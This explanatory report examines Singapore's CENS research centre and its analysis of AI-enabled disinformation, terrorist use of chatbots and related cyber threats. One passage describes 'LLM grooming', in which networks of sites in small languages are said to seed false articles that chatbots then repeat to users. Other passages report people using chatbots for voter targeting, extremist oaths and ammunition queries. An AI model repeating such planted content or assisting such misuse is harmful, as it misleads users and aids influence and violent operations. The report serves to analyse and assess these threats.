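# The Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS) in Singapore on AI-enabled disinformation, extremism and cyber threats

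## What is CENS, and what kind of work does it produce?

The Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS) is a research centre in Singapore that studies threats to national security short of open war, such as disinformation, foreign interference, radicalisation and cyber attacks. It is part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University, and opened on 1 April 2006, according to RSIS. Since about 2020, its analysts have also written about how artificial intelligence affects the threats they already studied, focusing first on deepfakes and then on generative AI.

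Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Misinformation is false or misleading content shared without that intent, such as a fake health warning forwarded by a relative who believes it. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Generative AI is a broader term for systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, including those a propagandist could use to write a thousand comments. CENS has its own umbrella term, DRUMS (distortions, rumours, untruths, misinformation and smears), which is also the name of its annual workshop.

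An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does, often with hidden authorship, and it need not contain a falsehood. At the 2023 workshop, Una Bērzina-Čerenkova, a China specialist at Riga Stradins University, explained that European governments assess "foreign information manipulation and interference" by looking first at the actor's behaviour (intent, coordination, attempts to manipulate) and second at the content, according to RSIS's *CENS Workshop on DRUMS 2023*. Using a network of fake accounts to spread a true story therefore still counts. Singapore's government calls a coordinated influence operation against the country a hostile information campaign.

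### Remit, leadership and neighbours

CENS's current description of itself, in RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026), lists cybersecurity, disinformation, foreign and economic interference, social resilience and radicalisation, plus the effect of new technologies on all of these, "especially from the perspective of small states and non-western regions". RSIS's *CENS’ Role in National Security* divides the work into four areas, which are cybersecurity, disinformation and hybrid threats (hostile acts that mix, say, hacking with economic pressure and propaganda), social resilience, and emerging technologies. AI appears only in one line under emerging technologies, next to quantum technology and supply chains. This fits CENS's output, which mostly treats AI as a tool used by propagandists, extremists and hackers, and seldom as a technology with problems of its own.

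Benjamin Ang heads the centre. He worked as a lawyer, a network administrator and a chief information officer before he turned to research, according to GovWare's conference biography, *Benjamin Ang*. His predecessor, Shashi Jayakumar, still held the post in November 2022. Ang also runs two other RSIS teams, Digital Impact Research and the Future Issues and Technology cluster (FIT), and it is hard to separate CENS's work from theirs. FIT works on AI and data, space, biotechnology and quantum technologies, and RSIS's *Future Issues And Technology (FIT)* lists among the cluster's 2025 publications a paper on inauthentic online networks by Ang and Dymples Leong, who both belong to CENS.

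The International Centre for Political Violence and Terrorism Research (ICPVTR) is a separate RSIS centre with its own analysts. Both it and CENS publish on how extremists use technology, so only the author's affiliation shows which centre an RSIS article on terrorists and AI came from. The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE) is also in Singapore, but it is separate from CENS and works for the region's defence ministers. ACICE and RSIS together organise a yearly meeting of defence officials and researchers, described in RSIS's *4th Digital Defence Symposium (DDS) 2026*.

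### Money and ties to the government

CENS does not give its budget or name its funders on the pages about its role and partners. The available evidence on funding is old and covers the whole school. In a report from about 2010, RSIS listed the Ministry of Defence, the Ministry of Home Affairs and the National Security Coordination Secretariat (NSCS) among its major sources of funds, and explained that they used its teaching and consultancy services. The NSCS is part of the Prime Minister's Office and coordinates the work of Singapore's security agencies.

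The working ties are much better documented. Every year CENS runs the Asia-Pacific Programme for Senior National Security Officers, a course for government officials from the region and beyond, with NSCS support, according to RSIS. The NSCS also supported the 2022 DRUMS workshop, according to RSIS's *Distortions, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation, and Smears (DRUMS)* (2022). Neither page specifies what form the support took. CENS reports that its analysts have lectured at the staff colleges of the armed forces and of the Home Team (the police and other services under the home affairs ministry). NSCS's *Useful Links* lists CENS first, above the ministries of home affairs and defence.

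Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page on Ang, written when he was deputy head, however, uses the phrase "an independent policy research think tank". The description may be partly fair, since analysts sign their own work and none of these ties shows that an official edits it. But CENS studies laws that this government wrote and enforces, including the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA), under which ministers can order corrections or removals, and the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act. Ang testified before the parliamentary committee on online falsehoods that preceded POFMA.

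CENS staff are well placed to explain what a Singapore law does and what officials fear. When they judge whether the law works, their view needs support from data gathered by someone with less at stake, and any criticism they make deserves more weight than usual. Critics do speak at CENS workshops. In 2023 Donato Vese of the University of Pisa warned that governments can use "fake news" laws to censor opinion they dislike, and Jun Liu of the University of Copenhagen argued that official rebuttals of rumours can backfire. According to the workshop report's summary, however, they took their examples from China and the United States, and neither discussed Singapore.

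### What the publications are worth

Most CENS publications are short and argue a case. *Disinformation and Online Harms*, a list of the centre's work in that field from January 2018 to July 2024, has 61 entries. Thirty-nine are newspaper op-eds or commentaries, and ten are reports on events. Only one is labelled "journal article", and it appeared in a yearbook of the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, a government body.

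The RSIS Commentary, the school's standard format, is a short, numbered, signed piece on a current question that gives the author's view rather than an official position of the school. CENS analysts reach a larger audience through op-eds in *The Straits Times*, *The Jakarta Post* and *The Diplomat*, an online magazine on Asian affairs. Both formats are good evidence of what an analyst thought in a given month, but weaker evidence about the events they discuss, because pieces this short mostly repeat facts that others established. To verify those facts, the reader has to go back to the original sources. The series can also be opaque. When an author withdrew a commentary in October 2024, RSIS kept its number in the list without the title or a reason.

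Policy reports and working papers have more room for evidence. An early one on disinformation, from March 2018, surveyed what governments and companies around the world were doing about fake news. CENS staff have also edited books, including a volume named after DRUMS (2019), *Disinformation and Fake News* (2020) and *Gender and Security in Digital Space* (2022). Each chapter in an edited book is its author's work, so a chapter by an outside contributor is not a CENS finding.

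Event reports need the most care, partly because they are long, detailed and easy to quote. CENS analysts take notes at a workshop and summarise each talk in a page or so. The 2023 report states that it gives the proceedings as its rapporteurs understood them, and that participants "neither reviewed nor approved" the text. The 2025 report similarly cautions that its authors' views are not the official position of RSIS. The summaries can contain errors. For example, the summary of the 2025 keynote says that cyber criminals were already using AI in the first era of the internet, which the speaker can hardly have meant. A striking claim in an event report is therefore a rapporteur's account of what a speaker said, which CENS has not tested and does not endorse by publishing it.

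### The DRUMS workshop

DRUMS, which began in 2017, is the centre's best-known event on disinformation and the source of much that circulates under the centre's name. Sources number the workshops differently. Abdul Rahman (2020), in *DRUMS*, counted the three webinars of December 2020 together as the fourth annual workshop, while RSIS's *CENS Workshop on DRUMS* (2023) counted each webinar separately, making the November 2022 workshop the seventh. The two counts agree only if no workshop took place in 2021. The first word of the name was "distortions" until 2023. The reports on the last two editions use "disinformation", though the invitation to the 2025 event still used "distortions".

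The table lists the last three editions with a published report. RSIS's *Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears (DRUMS) Conference 2024* (2025) is the source for the middle row.

| Dates | Participants | Speakers | Keynote speaker | AI in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 October 2023 | over 180 | 15 | Chris Riley, NATO | one panel of five, on generative AI and fact-checking |
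| 19–20 November 2024 | 180 | 15 | Graham Brookie, Digital Forensic Research Lab | one panel of four, on emerging technology |
| 28–29 October 2025 | 230 | 13 | Clint Watts, Microsoft | the keynote, and one panel of four, on AI in strategic communications |

The October 2025 edition, for example, drew officials, diplomats, academics and people from non-governmental organisations. Watts, who runs Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, spoke first, followed by four panels of three speakers each. The panellists included a French ambassador on interference in the South Pacific, a Lithuanian crisis-management adviser, the head of the International Fact-Checking Network and an editor from *The Straits Times* on how his newsroom uses AI. The report came out in July 2026, almost nine months later, which is a long delay given how quickly generative AI changes.

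That report, the long document most readers will find under the centre's name, records what thirteen invited speakers said but leaves out the session in which the organisers presented their own research. According to a shorter account, RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2025), CENS, FIT and Digital Impact Research opened the second day with studies of trust in AI, fakery on Chinese shopping platforms, the online "manosphere" and a tool for analysing influence operations.

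The choice of keynote speakers also fits poorly with CENS's stated remit of offering the perspective of small, non-western states. The centre gave the opening slot in three successive years to NATO, an American research lab and an American company. In feedback recorded in the 2023 report, participants asked for more Asian speakers, particularly "pro-east" ones, for balance. The panels are more mixed, with regular speakers on Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Taiwan.

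It is unclear whether DRUMS met in 2026. In July, RSIS's *Events for the Year* listed nothing under that name, but several entries had no title, including a two-day event on 3 and 4 November. CENS did schedule a workshop for 20 and 21 October on the "grey zone", the space between peace and war. The programme in RSIS's *CENS Workshop on “Contesting the Grey Zone”* (2026) included one panel on false narratives, conspiracy theory and the business of disinformation, and others on cyber threats and on the hostile use of civilian technology. CENS may have moved the subject of DRUMS into this wider event, or it may simply have held two events.

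### How AI entered the work

CENS's work on AI grew out of its work on fake news. In January 2018 six of its analysts published *Fake News: National Security in the Post-Truth Era*, and the survey of countermeasures followed in March. For the next two years the titles in the centre's list are about elections, legislation, hoaxes and, from early 2020, the pandemic. In March and April 2020 Jennifer Yang Hui wrote op-eds on the labelling of altered media and on political memes. Her article in *The Jakarta Post* of 17 December 2020, on how Indonesia could prepare for deepfakes, is the first entry in the list with an AI technique in its title.

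The next piece came more than a year later, in February 2022, when Routledge published Dymples Leong's chapter "Deep Fakes and Disinformation in Asia" in *Deep Fakes: Algorithms and Society*. (The centre's website swaps the two titles, which makes the chapter hard to trace.) The pace picked up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. RSIS's op-ed list has three pieces on AI within eleven days of March 2023. Ang, Jayakumar and Terence Ho discussed whether Singapore's civil servants should use ChatGPT; Asha Hemrajani asked whether the rest of Asia should copy China's new rules on deepfakes; and Leong (2023) returned to the subject of her chapter in *Deepfakes and Disinformation Pose a Growing Threat in Asia*, published in *The Diplomat*.

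DRUMS had a panel devoted to generative AI that October, and another in November 2024 that also covered other emerging technologies. By then, generative AI appeared throughout the centre's other work. Of the twelve entries in the centre's publication list from late July to late October 2024, four have AI or deepfakes in the title. They cover national defence, the detection of hostile memes, terrorism, and cooperation among Southeast Asian states against AI-powered influence operations.

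## How does generative AI change disinformation aimed at Singapore and its region?

Benjamin Ang argues that generative AI has made it very cheap to produce false videos about Singapore in bulk, and that those in Mandarin escape notice because most experts watch for disinformation in English. His article appeared in *The Straits Times* on 26 February 2026 and again in March as RSIS's *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026). The videos that prompted it were in Chinese, had titles such as "Singapore is starting to bleed", and claimed that the country's leaders were fighting among themselves. RSIS's *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024) describes an earlier deepfake, a television interview doctored in 2023 to show Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, promoting a cryptocurrency scheme.

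### The production line

An operator asks a language model, such as the Chinese systems DeepSeek or Ernie, to write a script about a political crisis. Software then reads the script in a synthetic voice. An automatic editor lays the voice over pictures, often stock video or old television footage, and adds captions. Many channels then post videos based on the same script, sometimes repeating it word for word. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, described much the same process on a Mandarin news programme in April, according to the NUS School of Computing's *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (2026).

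Ang puts the cost at US$1 to US$2 for each 20-minute video, so 300 videos, or 100 hours of material, would cost US$300 to US$600. He credits the figure to unnamed researchers, and it seems to cover production only. Running the accounts, buying followers or paying for bots would cost extra, but one person could afford even ten times as much.

The low price matters most when a platform removes a channel, because the operator loses little. The Singapore broadcaster CNA analysed nearly 300 such videos over three weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*. More than 30 YouTube channels had uploaded them, and seven in ten attacked Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The channels also added many hashtags about Singapore or Wong so that people searching YouTube in Chinese for either would find the videos. YouTube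 shut down the channels CNA had flagged, Malay Mail (2026) reported. On 5 March, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told Parliament that similar videos and accounts had already resurfaced.

It is less clear who watched the videos. They had drawn millions of views, but experts told CNA that bots might account for some of those views. The subtitles used traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, whereas Singapore uses simplified ones. The same channels attacked other world leaders. Singaporeans may therefore have been only part of the intended audience.

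Ang writes that his team examined these channels and found that some used recycled footage while others showed a single influencer talking to the camera. He does not say how many channels the team examined, how it chose them, how it decided that AI had made a video, how many people in Singapore saw one, or who ran the channels. He suggests that the motive could be politics, advertising revenue, or building a loyal audience to defraud later. These motives would call for quite different responses, but he gives no evidence for choosing between them.

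### The language gap

Ang also argues that platforms and experts have a "linguistic blind spot". He says platforms moderate English content fairly well, but their automatic filters miss slang, nuance and cultural context in other languages. Most experts also monitor in English, so they miss the early signs of a campaign in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, Singapore's other official languages. Nearly half of residents speak mainly English at home, according to the 2020 census, and language use varies with age, education, income and immigration status. People who get their news in different languages could come to believe different versions of the same event.

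A correction can fail for the same reason. Someone who has watched an exciting Mandarin video may never see the English press release that rebuts it. Even if they do, the video's makers can present the rebuttal as an attempt by an English-speaking elite to suppress a truth that only Mandarin speakers dare to hear. Ang therefore wants trusted speakers to answer a claim in its original language and on the platform where it began.

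The argument is plausible, but Ang supports it with little evidence from Singapore. He cites research from the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* on monitoring in general and says the same pattern holds in Singapore, but he doesn't count fact-checks or takedowns by language. The February videos are also an awkward example, because a correction did exist in Chinese. CNA, an English-language outlet, investigated the videos, and *Lianhe Zaobao*, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily, carried the government's statement, according to MDDI. Ang has no data on whether the correction reached the people who had watched the videos. Malay and Tamil speakers may well be worse served, but he gives no example in either language.

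The government was also less worried about these particular videos. MDDI told Parliament that people in Singapore would recognise the stories as obvious fabrications, which was one of its reasons for not ordering corrections. It cited no audience research either.

### Harmless-looking sites and pages

Disinformation networks were repeating themselves under many names before cheap AI video existed. *Inauthentic Local Lifestyle and News Websites and the Challenge for Media Literacy* (Ang and Leong, October 2024) described several kinds of deceptive website, including news sites written by AI, benign-looking sites that can carry disinformation, and copies of respected news sites promoted by fake social media accounts. AI-written sites have multiplied since then. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 3,006 "AI content farms" in March 2026, up from 2,089 five months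 earlier, according to The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026).

Another report from the same month, RSIS's *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024), assessed whether two networks, Haixun and SeaPRwire, could serve a hostile information campaign in Singapore. It used the security company Mandiant's definition of inauthentic news sites, which present themselves as independent outlets from different regions but are run by a single operator in one place. The report relied on open-source methods and circumstantial evidence, which can link sites to one operator more easily than they can show who directs the operator or why. Mandiant had described the Haixun network in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the network's operators did not need today's AI tools to build it.

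The same tactic appeared on Facebook in June 2026, though AI played only a small part. On 6 June the police ordered Google, Meta and X to block 14 posts, mostly in Chinese, which claimed among other things that Singapore's multiracial policy was a façade and that its culture was fundamentally Chinese. Edwin Tong, the law minister and second home affairs minister, said there was no evidence of a campaign by any government and that the material was "likely generated organically by various foreign netizens", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Doorstop by Mr Edwin Tong* (2026). A reporter raised AI, but Tong did not address it.

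The ministry complained that the posts selectively used images and footage of crowds in Little India and of Indian worshippers at a festival. In *Behind the anti-Indian posts*, Hamzah (2026) examined five of the accounts for *The Straits Times* and found that one flagged video, made to look like a news broadcast, appeared to be AI-generated. In a July commentary for RSIS, not CENS, RSIS dean Kumar Ramakrishna attributed the posts to the spread of far-right ideas about outsiders replacing a native majority, and did not mention AI.

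One Facebook page in Hamzah's sample had more than 86,000 followers. It began in 2020 as a fan page for a Taiwanese actor, then became a page of Malaysian trivia, and in 2022 took its present name, which translates as Singapore Fun House. Seven of its nine managers were in Hong Kong and none appeared to be in Singapore. The page mixed gossip and food reviews with the anti-Indian material and linked to websites run by Wubianjie, a digital marketing company in China. Taiwan's National Security Bureau has accused Wubianjie of posting on soft topics to widen its reach before trying to sway public opinion. Reporters Without Borders says the company controls hundreds of Facebook pages that include narratives aligned with Beijing's perspective. Ang and Leong had warned about a similar tactic, the use of benign-looking websites.

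None of this proves that Tong was wrong. A month later, his colleague Goh Pei Ming said there was still no evidence of coordination by any particular government or organisation (Hamzah, 2026, *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space*). A commercial network can also pick up material that individuals made for their own reasons. *Inside China's traffic-driven self-media commentary industry that turns clicks into yuan* (Kok and Yew, 2026) found that independent Chinese commentators earn money from clicks, mostly from viewers in China, and that disparaging foreign countries is a safe way to get clicks because censors tend to leave such content alone. One of the YouTube channels involved had 199 subscribers, while the account of the same name on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had more than five million followers. How the posts got from Chinese platforms to Facebook, YouTube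 and X remains unclear.

### Presenters who do not exist

The campaign that best fits Ang's description became public after he wrote. In July 2026, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) identified about 500 videos that made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia and had drawn more than 3 million views in total. Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) reported that they came from a network of at least 30 accounts, which posted over 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. AI had generated or altered more than 98% of them, and most showed a young woman presenting the news.

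The accounts reused scripts, voices and faces and posted at similar times, so that one producer could look like many independent sources. Half of them shared audio tracks, The News International reported. One video claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had travelled to plead with China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass Singapore's port. He made no such trip. Others claimed that policies discriminating against Malaysian Chinese were holding Malaysia back, a much more sensitive claim because it builds on a real ethnic grievance. Experts at Nanyang Technological University told CNA that such a network can have an effect without convincing anyone of a particular story. Repetition makes the claims familiar, and people may start to doubt what the government tells them.

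Three million views across 500 videos is an average of about 6,000 each. A second investigation that month, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026), found more than a million views for videos that used the face of Alibaba's founder, or roughly 4,000 each. These averages are modest, and the figures do not show how many viewers lived in Singapore. But an operator without a single widely watched video can still draw a million or more views by producing several hundred that each get a few thousand.

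The autumn cases show fewer signs of AI. In November, CNA's *Why Singapore is a prime target for disinformation campaigns* (2026) covered a false story about a secret meeting with Singapore's ambassador to Indonesia. Like the invented shipping route, the story drew on relations with a neighbour, but CNA's summary does not mention AI. Later that month, CNA's *Distorted ‘facts’, personal attacks* (2026) found over 180 videos by CTi News, a Taiwanese news channel, that repeated inaccurate or unsupported claims from Chinese social media or twisted real events. An established broadcaster can spread falsehoods without faking presenters or an audience because it already has both.

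### Does AI make disinformation more effective?

Judging by RSIS's published summaries, several speakers at the DRUMS workshop in October 2025 were more sceptical than Ang was in the commentary. Clint Watts of Microsoft described "AI-first actors", groups that plan an influence operation around generative AI from the start and sell or supply content to companies, political groups and states. He said they can produce large volumes of propaganda, but much of it is poor, which may gradually reduce engagement. He thought China's covert disinformation had achieved less than press coverage suggests, and less than China's openly run state media.

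Watts considered fake audio more effective than fake video, partly because it takes less data and computing power to make. He thought people were more likely to believe a fake during a disaster, when reports conflict, or when they are alone and have nobody to check it with, and less likely when they know the person being impersonated. On this reasoning, a fake of Lawrence Wong should do worse in Singapore than a fake of an obscure official or an invented presenter, whom nobody knows. But in NUS School of Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*, Tung warned that "detection does not equal rejection", since people keep watching things they half suspect are synthetic.

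Sahana Udupa, a media anthropologist at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, argued that distribution matters more than the sophistication of the technology. She said some current AI fakes are "socially shallow" and easy to debunk, but gain traction when they fit a story that people already find powerful. She gave the example of WhatsApp, where party workers join neighbourhood or family groups and members feel obliged to agree with posts from people they trust, such as older relatives. She also distinguished "thin" fakes, which can be little more than jokes and memes, from "thick" ones, which may combine AI with crude editing and real phone footage. This distinction suits the June posts well, since they used real street scenes and appealed to existing resentment.

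Benjamin Loh of Monash University Malaysia made the related point that TikTok's algorithm rewards direct engagement by visible people, which has made the old networks of bots less useful in Malaysian politics. The AI-generated women that CNA found nine months later look like an attempt to get around this by fabricating such people. It had only limited success, with about 6,000 views a video.

AI could still have a large effect if Udupa is right, because it can help with distribution too. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that someone had used its Claude model to build a voter-targeting system covering all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, according to CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026). Such a system helps a campaign decide whom to approach, a task that once required consultants and a lot of data work.

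According to Ben Schultz of the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, websites under Kremlin control publish false articles in less common languages such as Gaelic or Māori, and chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek then offer them to users as legitimate search results. Schultz calls this "LLM grooming" (an LLM, or large language model, is the system behind a chatbot) and said the network of websites was expanding from Europe to countries including Singapore. The summary of his talk includes no measure of how often chatbots repeated the false claims. If he is right, a fake news site with almost no human visitors could still do harm, and Ang's language gap would extend to chatbots, since fewer reliable articles compete with the false ones in a small language.

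The closest regional case at the workshop was the 2025 border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia. Surachanee Sriyai of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, said that neither government used AI but that people outside government did, "to great effect". One deepfake image showed the Cambodian spokesperson Maly Socheata being overly friendly with Hun Sen, the president of the senate. False stories spread in the lulls between official announcements, and Thailand's defence, digital and foreign ministries did not coordinate what they released. The summary does not measure the "great effect", and much of what she described was poor official communication, which would have left room for rumours even without AI.

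### How much of it do people see?

Carol Soon of the National University of Singapore presented the only figure on audience exposure in these talks. In a survey about the run-up to Singapore's May 2025 general election, one in three respondents said they regularly encountered AI-manipulated content. The RSIS summary does not give the sample size or the wording of the question, so readers cannot tell whether "AI-manipulated content" meant only deceptive content or also included jokes and obvious cartoons. Soon pointed out that candidates can use AI in seemingly harmless ways, such as making themselves look friendlier, and thought this could distract voters from policy.

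She offered three reasons why the figure was not higher. People who could have abused the technology may have held back, a 2024 law on election advertising may have deterred them, or some fakes may have been so realistic that voters did not notice them. There was not much manipulated content if either of the first two explanations is right, but more than the survey could detect if the third is. A survey of what people remember seeing cannot show which explanation is right, and some respondents will also have mistaken real footage for AI.

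Counting videos avoids relying on people's memory, though counts also have gaps. In April 2025, two weeks before the election, CNA found 11 potentially problematic AI videos about it, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The most widely circulated had more than 70,000 plays and a synthetic voice-over in Thai, a language few Singaporean voters speak. In each of its later investigations, CNA found hundreds of videos. It covered longer periods and was looking for networks, so the rise from 11 does not measure growth, but it is hard to explain by those differences alone.

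## What does CENS say about AI in online extremism and cyber attacks?

Asha Hemrajani, a senior fellow at CENS, argues in *The Use of AI in Terrorism*, an RSIS commentary published in August 2024, that AI can help terrorists spread propaganda, recruit members and raise money. Much like Ang's later work on cheap AI video, the commentary starts from the premise that AI tools now require little money, training or coding skill. Hemrajani supports her claim about propaganda with evidence, but her claims about recruitment and fundraising rest mostly on what the technology could do.

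### Propaganda, recruitment and money

Hemrajani's best evidence is a February 2024 study of 286 AI-made or AI-enhanced items that accounts supporting Islamic State (ISIS) had created or shared on four large social media platforms. The group's flag and guns were the most common images. She also cites Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative launched by the United Nations, which reported in 2023 that extremists had begun using generative AI. A media outlet linked to al-Qaeda had laid its slogans over images that analysts thought came from free AI tools.

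She concludes from this that terrorist "operatives" have become adept with AI. That goes too far, because the accounts in the study belonged to supporters, who may not be members of any organisation. A collection of 286 items also cannot show what share of Islamic State propaganda involves AI, or whether it persuaded anyone. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise the habit of portraying extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology.

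Later evidence does support her on propaganda. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian reviewed the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They write that Islamic State's Khorasan branch produced deepfake news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, and has reportedly run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023. They add that most propaganda fails anyway, and that cheaper production does not make it more convincing.

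Almost all the uses of AI in recruitment that Hemrajani describes are possibilities. A group could use AI to search data for people who seem open to radicalisation, write messages to suit each of them, and deliver the messages through a chatbot. Her main source, a UN study, also reports concerns about what such tools might do. Her one demonstration is an experiment in which a chatbot "recruited" Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation. The experiment suggests that a chatbot can imitate a recruiter, but the reviewer was an unlikely recruit.

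The section on money is weaker. Hemrajani mentions suspicions that cryptocurrency helped finance the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Sri Lanka in 2019, and American sanctions on a currency exchange in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In her account, none of these cases involved AI. She suggests that terrorists could use AI to trade cryptocurrency more profitably, or to steal it. She calls the theft "foreseeable" and cites a sharp rise in cryptocurrency thefts, including a US$308 million loss at a Japanese exchange, but she links none of them to terrorists. Anyone can use the same trading software, and a group short of funds would be taking a large risk in such a volatile market.

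She gives real examples of getting past social media moderation, but for banks' identity checks she cites only a fraud-detection company's study of commercial products. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to help terrorists' finances mainly through ordinary fraud, such as fake charities and forged documents. That seems more likely than clever trading, because criminals already make money this way and terrorists have often borrowed their methods. It also fits Hemrajani's passing remark that fraudsters have used cloned voices to trick people into sending money.

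### Chatbots in the Singapore cases

Singapore's Internal Security Department (ISD) has since published cases that can be used to check the forecast about recruitment. ISD investigates people under the Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial. Its accounts are unusually detailed, but they rest on its own investigations, and no court has tested them.

ISD's *Singapore Terrorism Threat Assessment Report 2025* (2025) describes three teenagers who used chatbots. A 17-year-old ISIS supporter, whom ISD detained in September 2024, used one to write his oath of allegiance and a declaration of armed jihad that he hoped would inspire other Muslims in Singapore. Another 17-year-old, a far-right supporter detained in March 2025, asked a chatbot about producing ammunition. A 15-year-old girl swore allegiance to an "ISIS chatbot" in mid-2023 and saw herself as a member of ISIS from then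 on.

Hemrajani expected terrorist groups to use AI to find and court recruits, but the two boys went to the chatbot themselves and already held extremist views when they did. The girl's case comes closer to the forecast, but she was drawn in more by a social media algorithm that recommended ISIS material and supporters to her, and by at least eight short online romances with supporters abroad. It is also unclear whether her chatbot was generative AI, since a simple scripted program could accept an oath. ISD's passage on AI cites the two boys but not the girl.

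The ammunition query shows a gap in Hemrajani's scheme, which does not cover attack planning. ISD found "no indication" that anyone had used AI in an attack plot in Singapore, although the boy made his query while planning an attack there. Perhaps ISD does not count an unproductive search as use. CSIS reports a graver allegation from India, where investigators say in a charge sheet that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had consulted YouTube and ChatGPT about making an explosive weapon.

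Byman and Subrahmanian nonetheless expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups avoid experiments because a failure can expose their members and the old methods work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade. Attackers who use AI to explain a procedure still need nerve, practice and trusted accomplices, so Byman and Subrahmanian foresee a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the journal *CTC Sentinel*, similarly finds limited evidence that generative AI has made terrorists much more capable.

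The Singapore cases fit this view better than they fit Hemrajani's claim that terrorists' use of AI is "fast being realised". But the CSIS judgement is also a forecast, based on how terrorists adopted earlier technologies. None of those technologies could answer a beginner's follow-up questions, and Byman and Subrahmanian call for regular reappraisal as AI models improve.

### Grievance and online networks

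Yasmine Wong, an associate research fellow at CENS, has a different explanation for extremism among young Singaporeans, and AI plays little part in it. After writing about misogyny in 2024, she examined the far right in *Global Far Right Narratives Find Resonance in Singapore*, published by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in October 2025. She tries to explain why white supremacist ideas appeal to young men who are Chinese or Indian.

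Wong argues that the far right gives its followers a way to see themselves as victims, which people can adapt to almost any society. Western followers believe that immigrants are replacing a white majority. Nick Lee Xing Qiu, an 18-year-old Singaporean who role-played the Christchurch mosque gunman in an online game, believed instead that a growing Malay minority threatened the Chinese majority. Such ideas spread across borders through online networks and take hold where they fit local resentments. Wong finds the same pattern among Singapore's incels, men who blame women and feminism for their lack of sexual relationships. In interviews, they spoke of "female privilege", an idea they had picked up from foreign websites.

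She comes closest to discussing AI when she says that social media algorithms reward extreme statements over moderate ones. These algorithms are AI in the broad sense, but they were shaping what people saw long before generative AI, and Hemrajani does not discuss them. They may matter more than chatbots. According to ISD, the average time a person took to become radicalised fell from 24 months before 2015 to 12 months between 2021 and 2025. ISD blames recommendation algorithms and online groups that repeat the same views.

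ISD's cases support the core of Wong's account. The idea that outsiders are replacing a native majority had influenced all four far-right youths in ISD's 2025 report, and they had adapted it to Asia. ISD's *Issuance of Orders of Detention under the Internal Security Act* (2026) describes a more recent case that shows the role of grievance even more clearly. A 14-year-old who said he had been bullied came across games on Roblox that recreated school shootings, and he identified with the killers. He then took up ideas from both ISIS and neo-Nazis, which contradict each other but both gave him a justification for violence. He was planning a mass stabbing at his school when ISD arrested him in May 2026.

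Wong has less support for her larger claim that the gains of progressive politics in Singapore have created an opening for the far right because conservatives feel under threat. She concedes that little is known about how the young men in her examples became radicalised, and that it is uncertain whether conservative anxieties feed the far right. She also cites a 2021 YouGov survey in which 64 per cent of respondents thought opinion online had become more polarised, but the survey measured people's impressions and does not show that anyone became an extremist. The 14-year-old complained about his schoolmates and teachers, with no sign of a reaction against progressive politics.

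The number of young people in such cases has risen sharply. ISD's *Singapore Terrorism Threat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) counts 4 youth cases under the Internal Security Act between 2017 and 2021, and 15 since 2022. In its summary, ISD points to social media and online games and does not mention chatbots, though the timing would also fit an explanation based on AI, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The numbers are small and include only the young people ISD acted against, so part of the rise may reflect more reports from families and schools, which ISD has been asking for.

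Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues in an April 2026 report that terrorism research has concentrated on the misuse of AI and neglected the structural causes of violence, according to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026). Hemrajani's commentary is about misuse and Wong's is about grievance, and neither connects the two. One possible connection is chatbot companionship, which Byman and Subrahmanian think may be AI's most socially significant effect in this field. They suggest that a chatbot could agree with a lonely teenager's complaints for months without a recruiter having planned it, but none of the three Singapore chatbot cases clearly shows this.

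### A hacked website and a fake president

One of the three detentions that ISD announced in July 2026 also involved cyber attacks. In mid-2025 Tan Jun Jie, a 19-year-old ISIS supporter, used malware he had downloaded to try to knock the websites of several Muslim organisations offline by flooding them with traffic, but the sites stayed up. ISD calls him the first self-radicalised person it has dealt with under the act to attempt cyber attacks for his beliefs, and does not mention AI. Like the teenagers who used chatbots, he found a ready-made tool online and achieved little with it.

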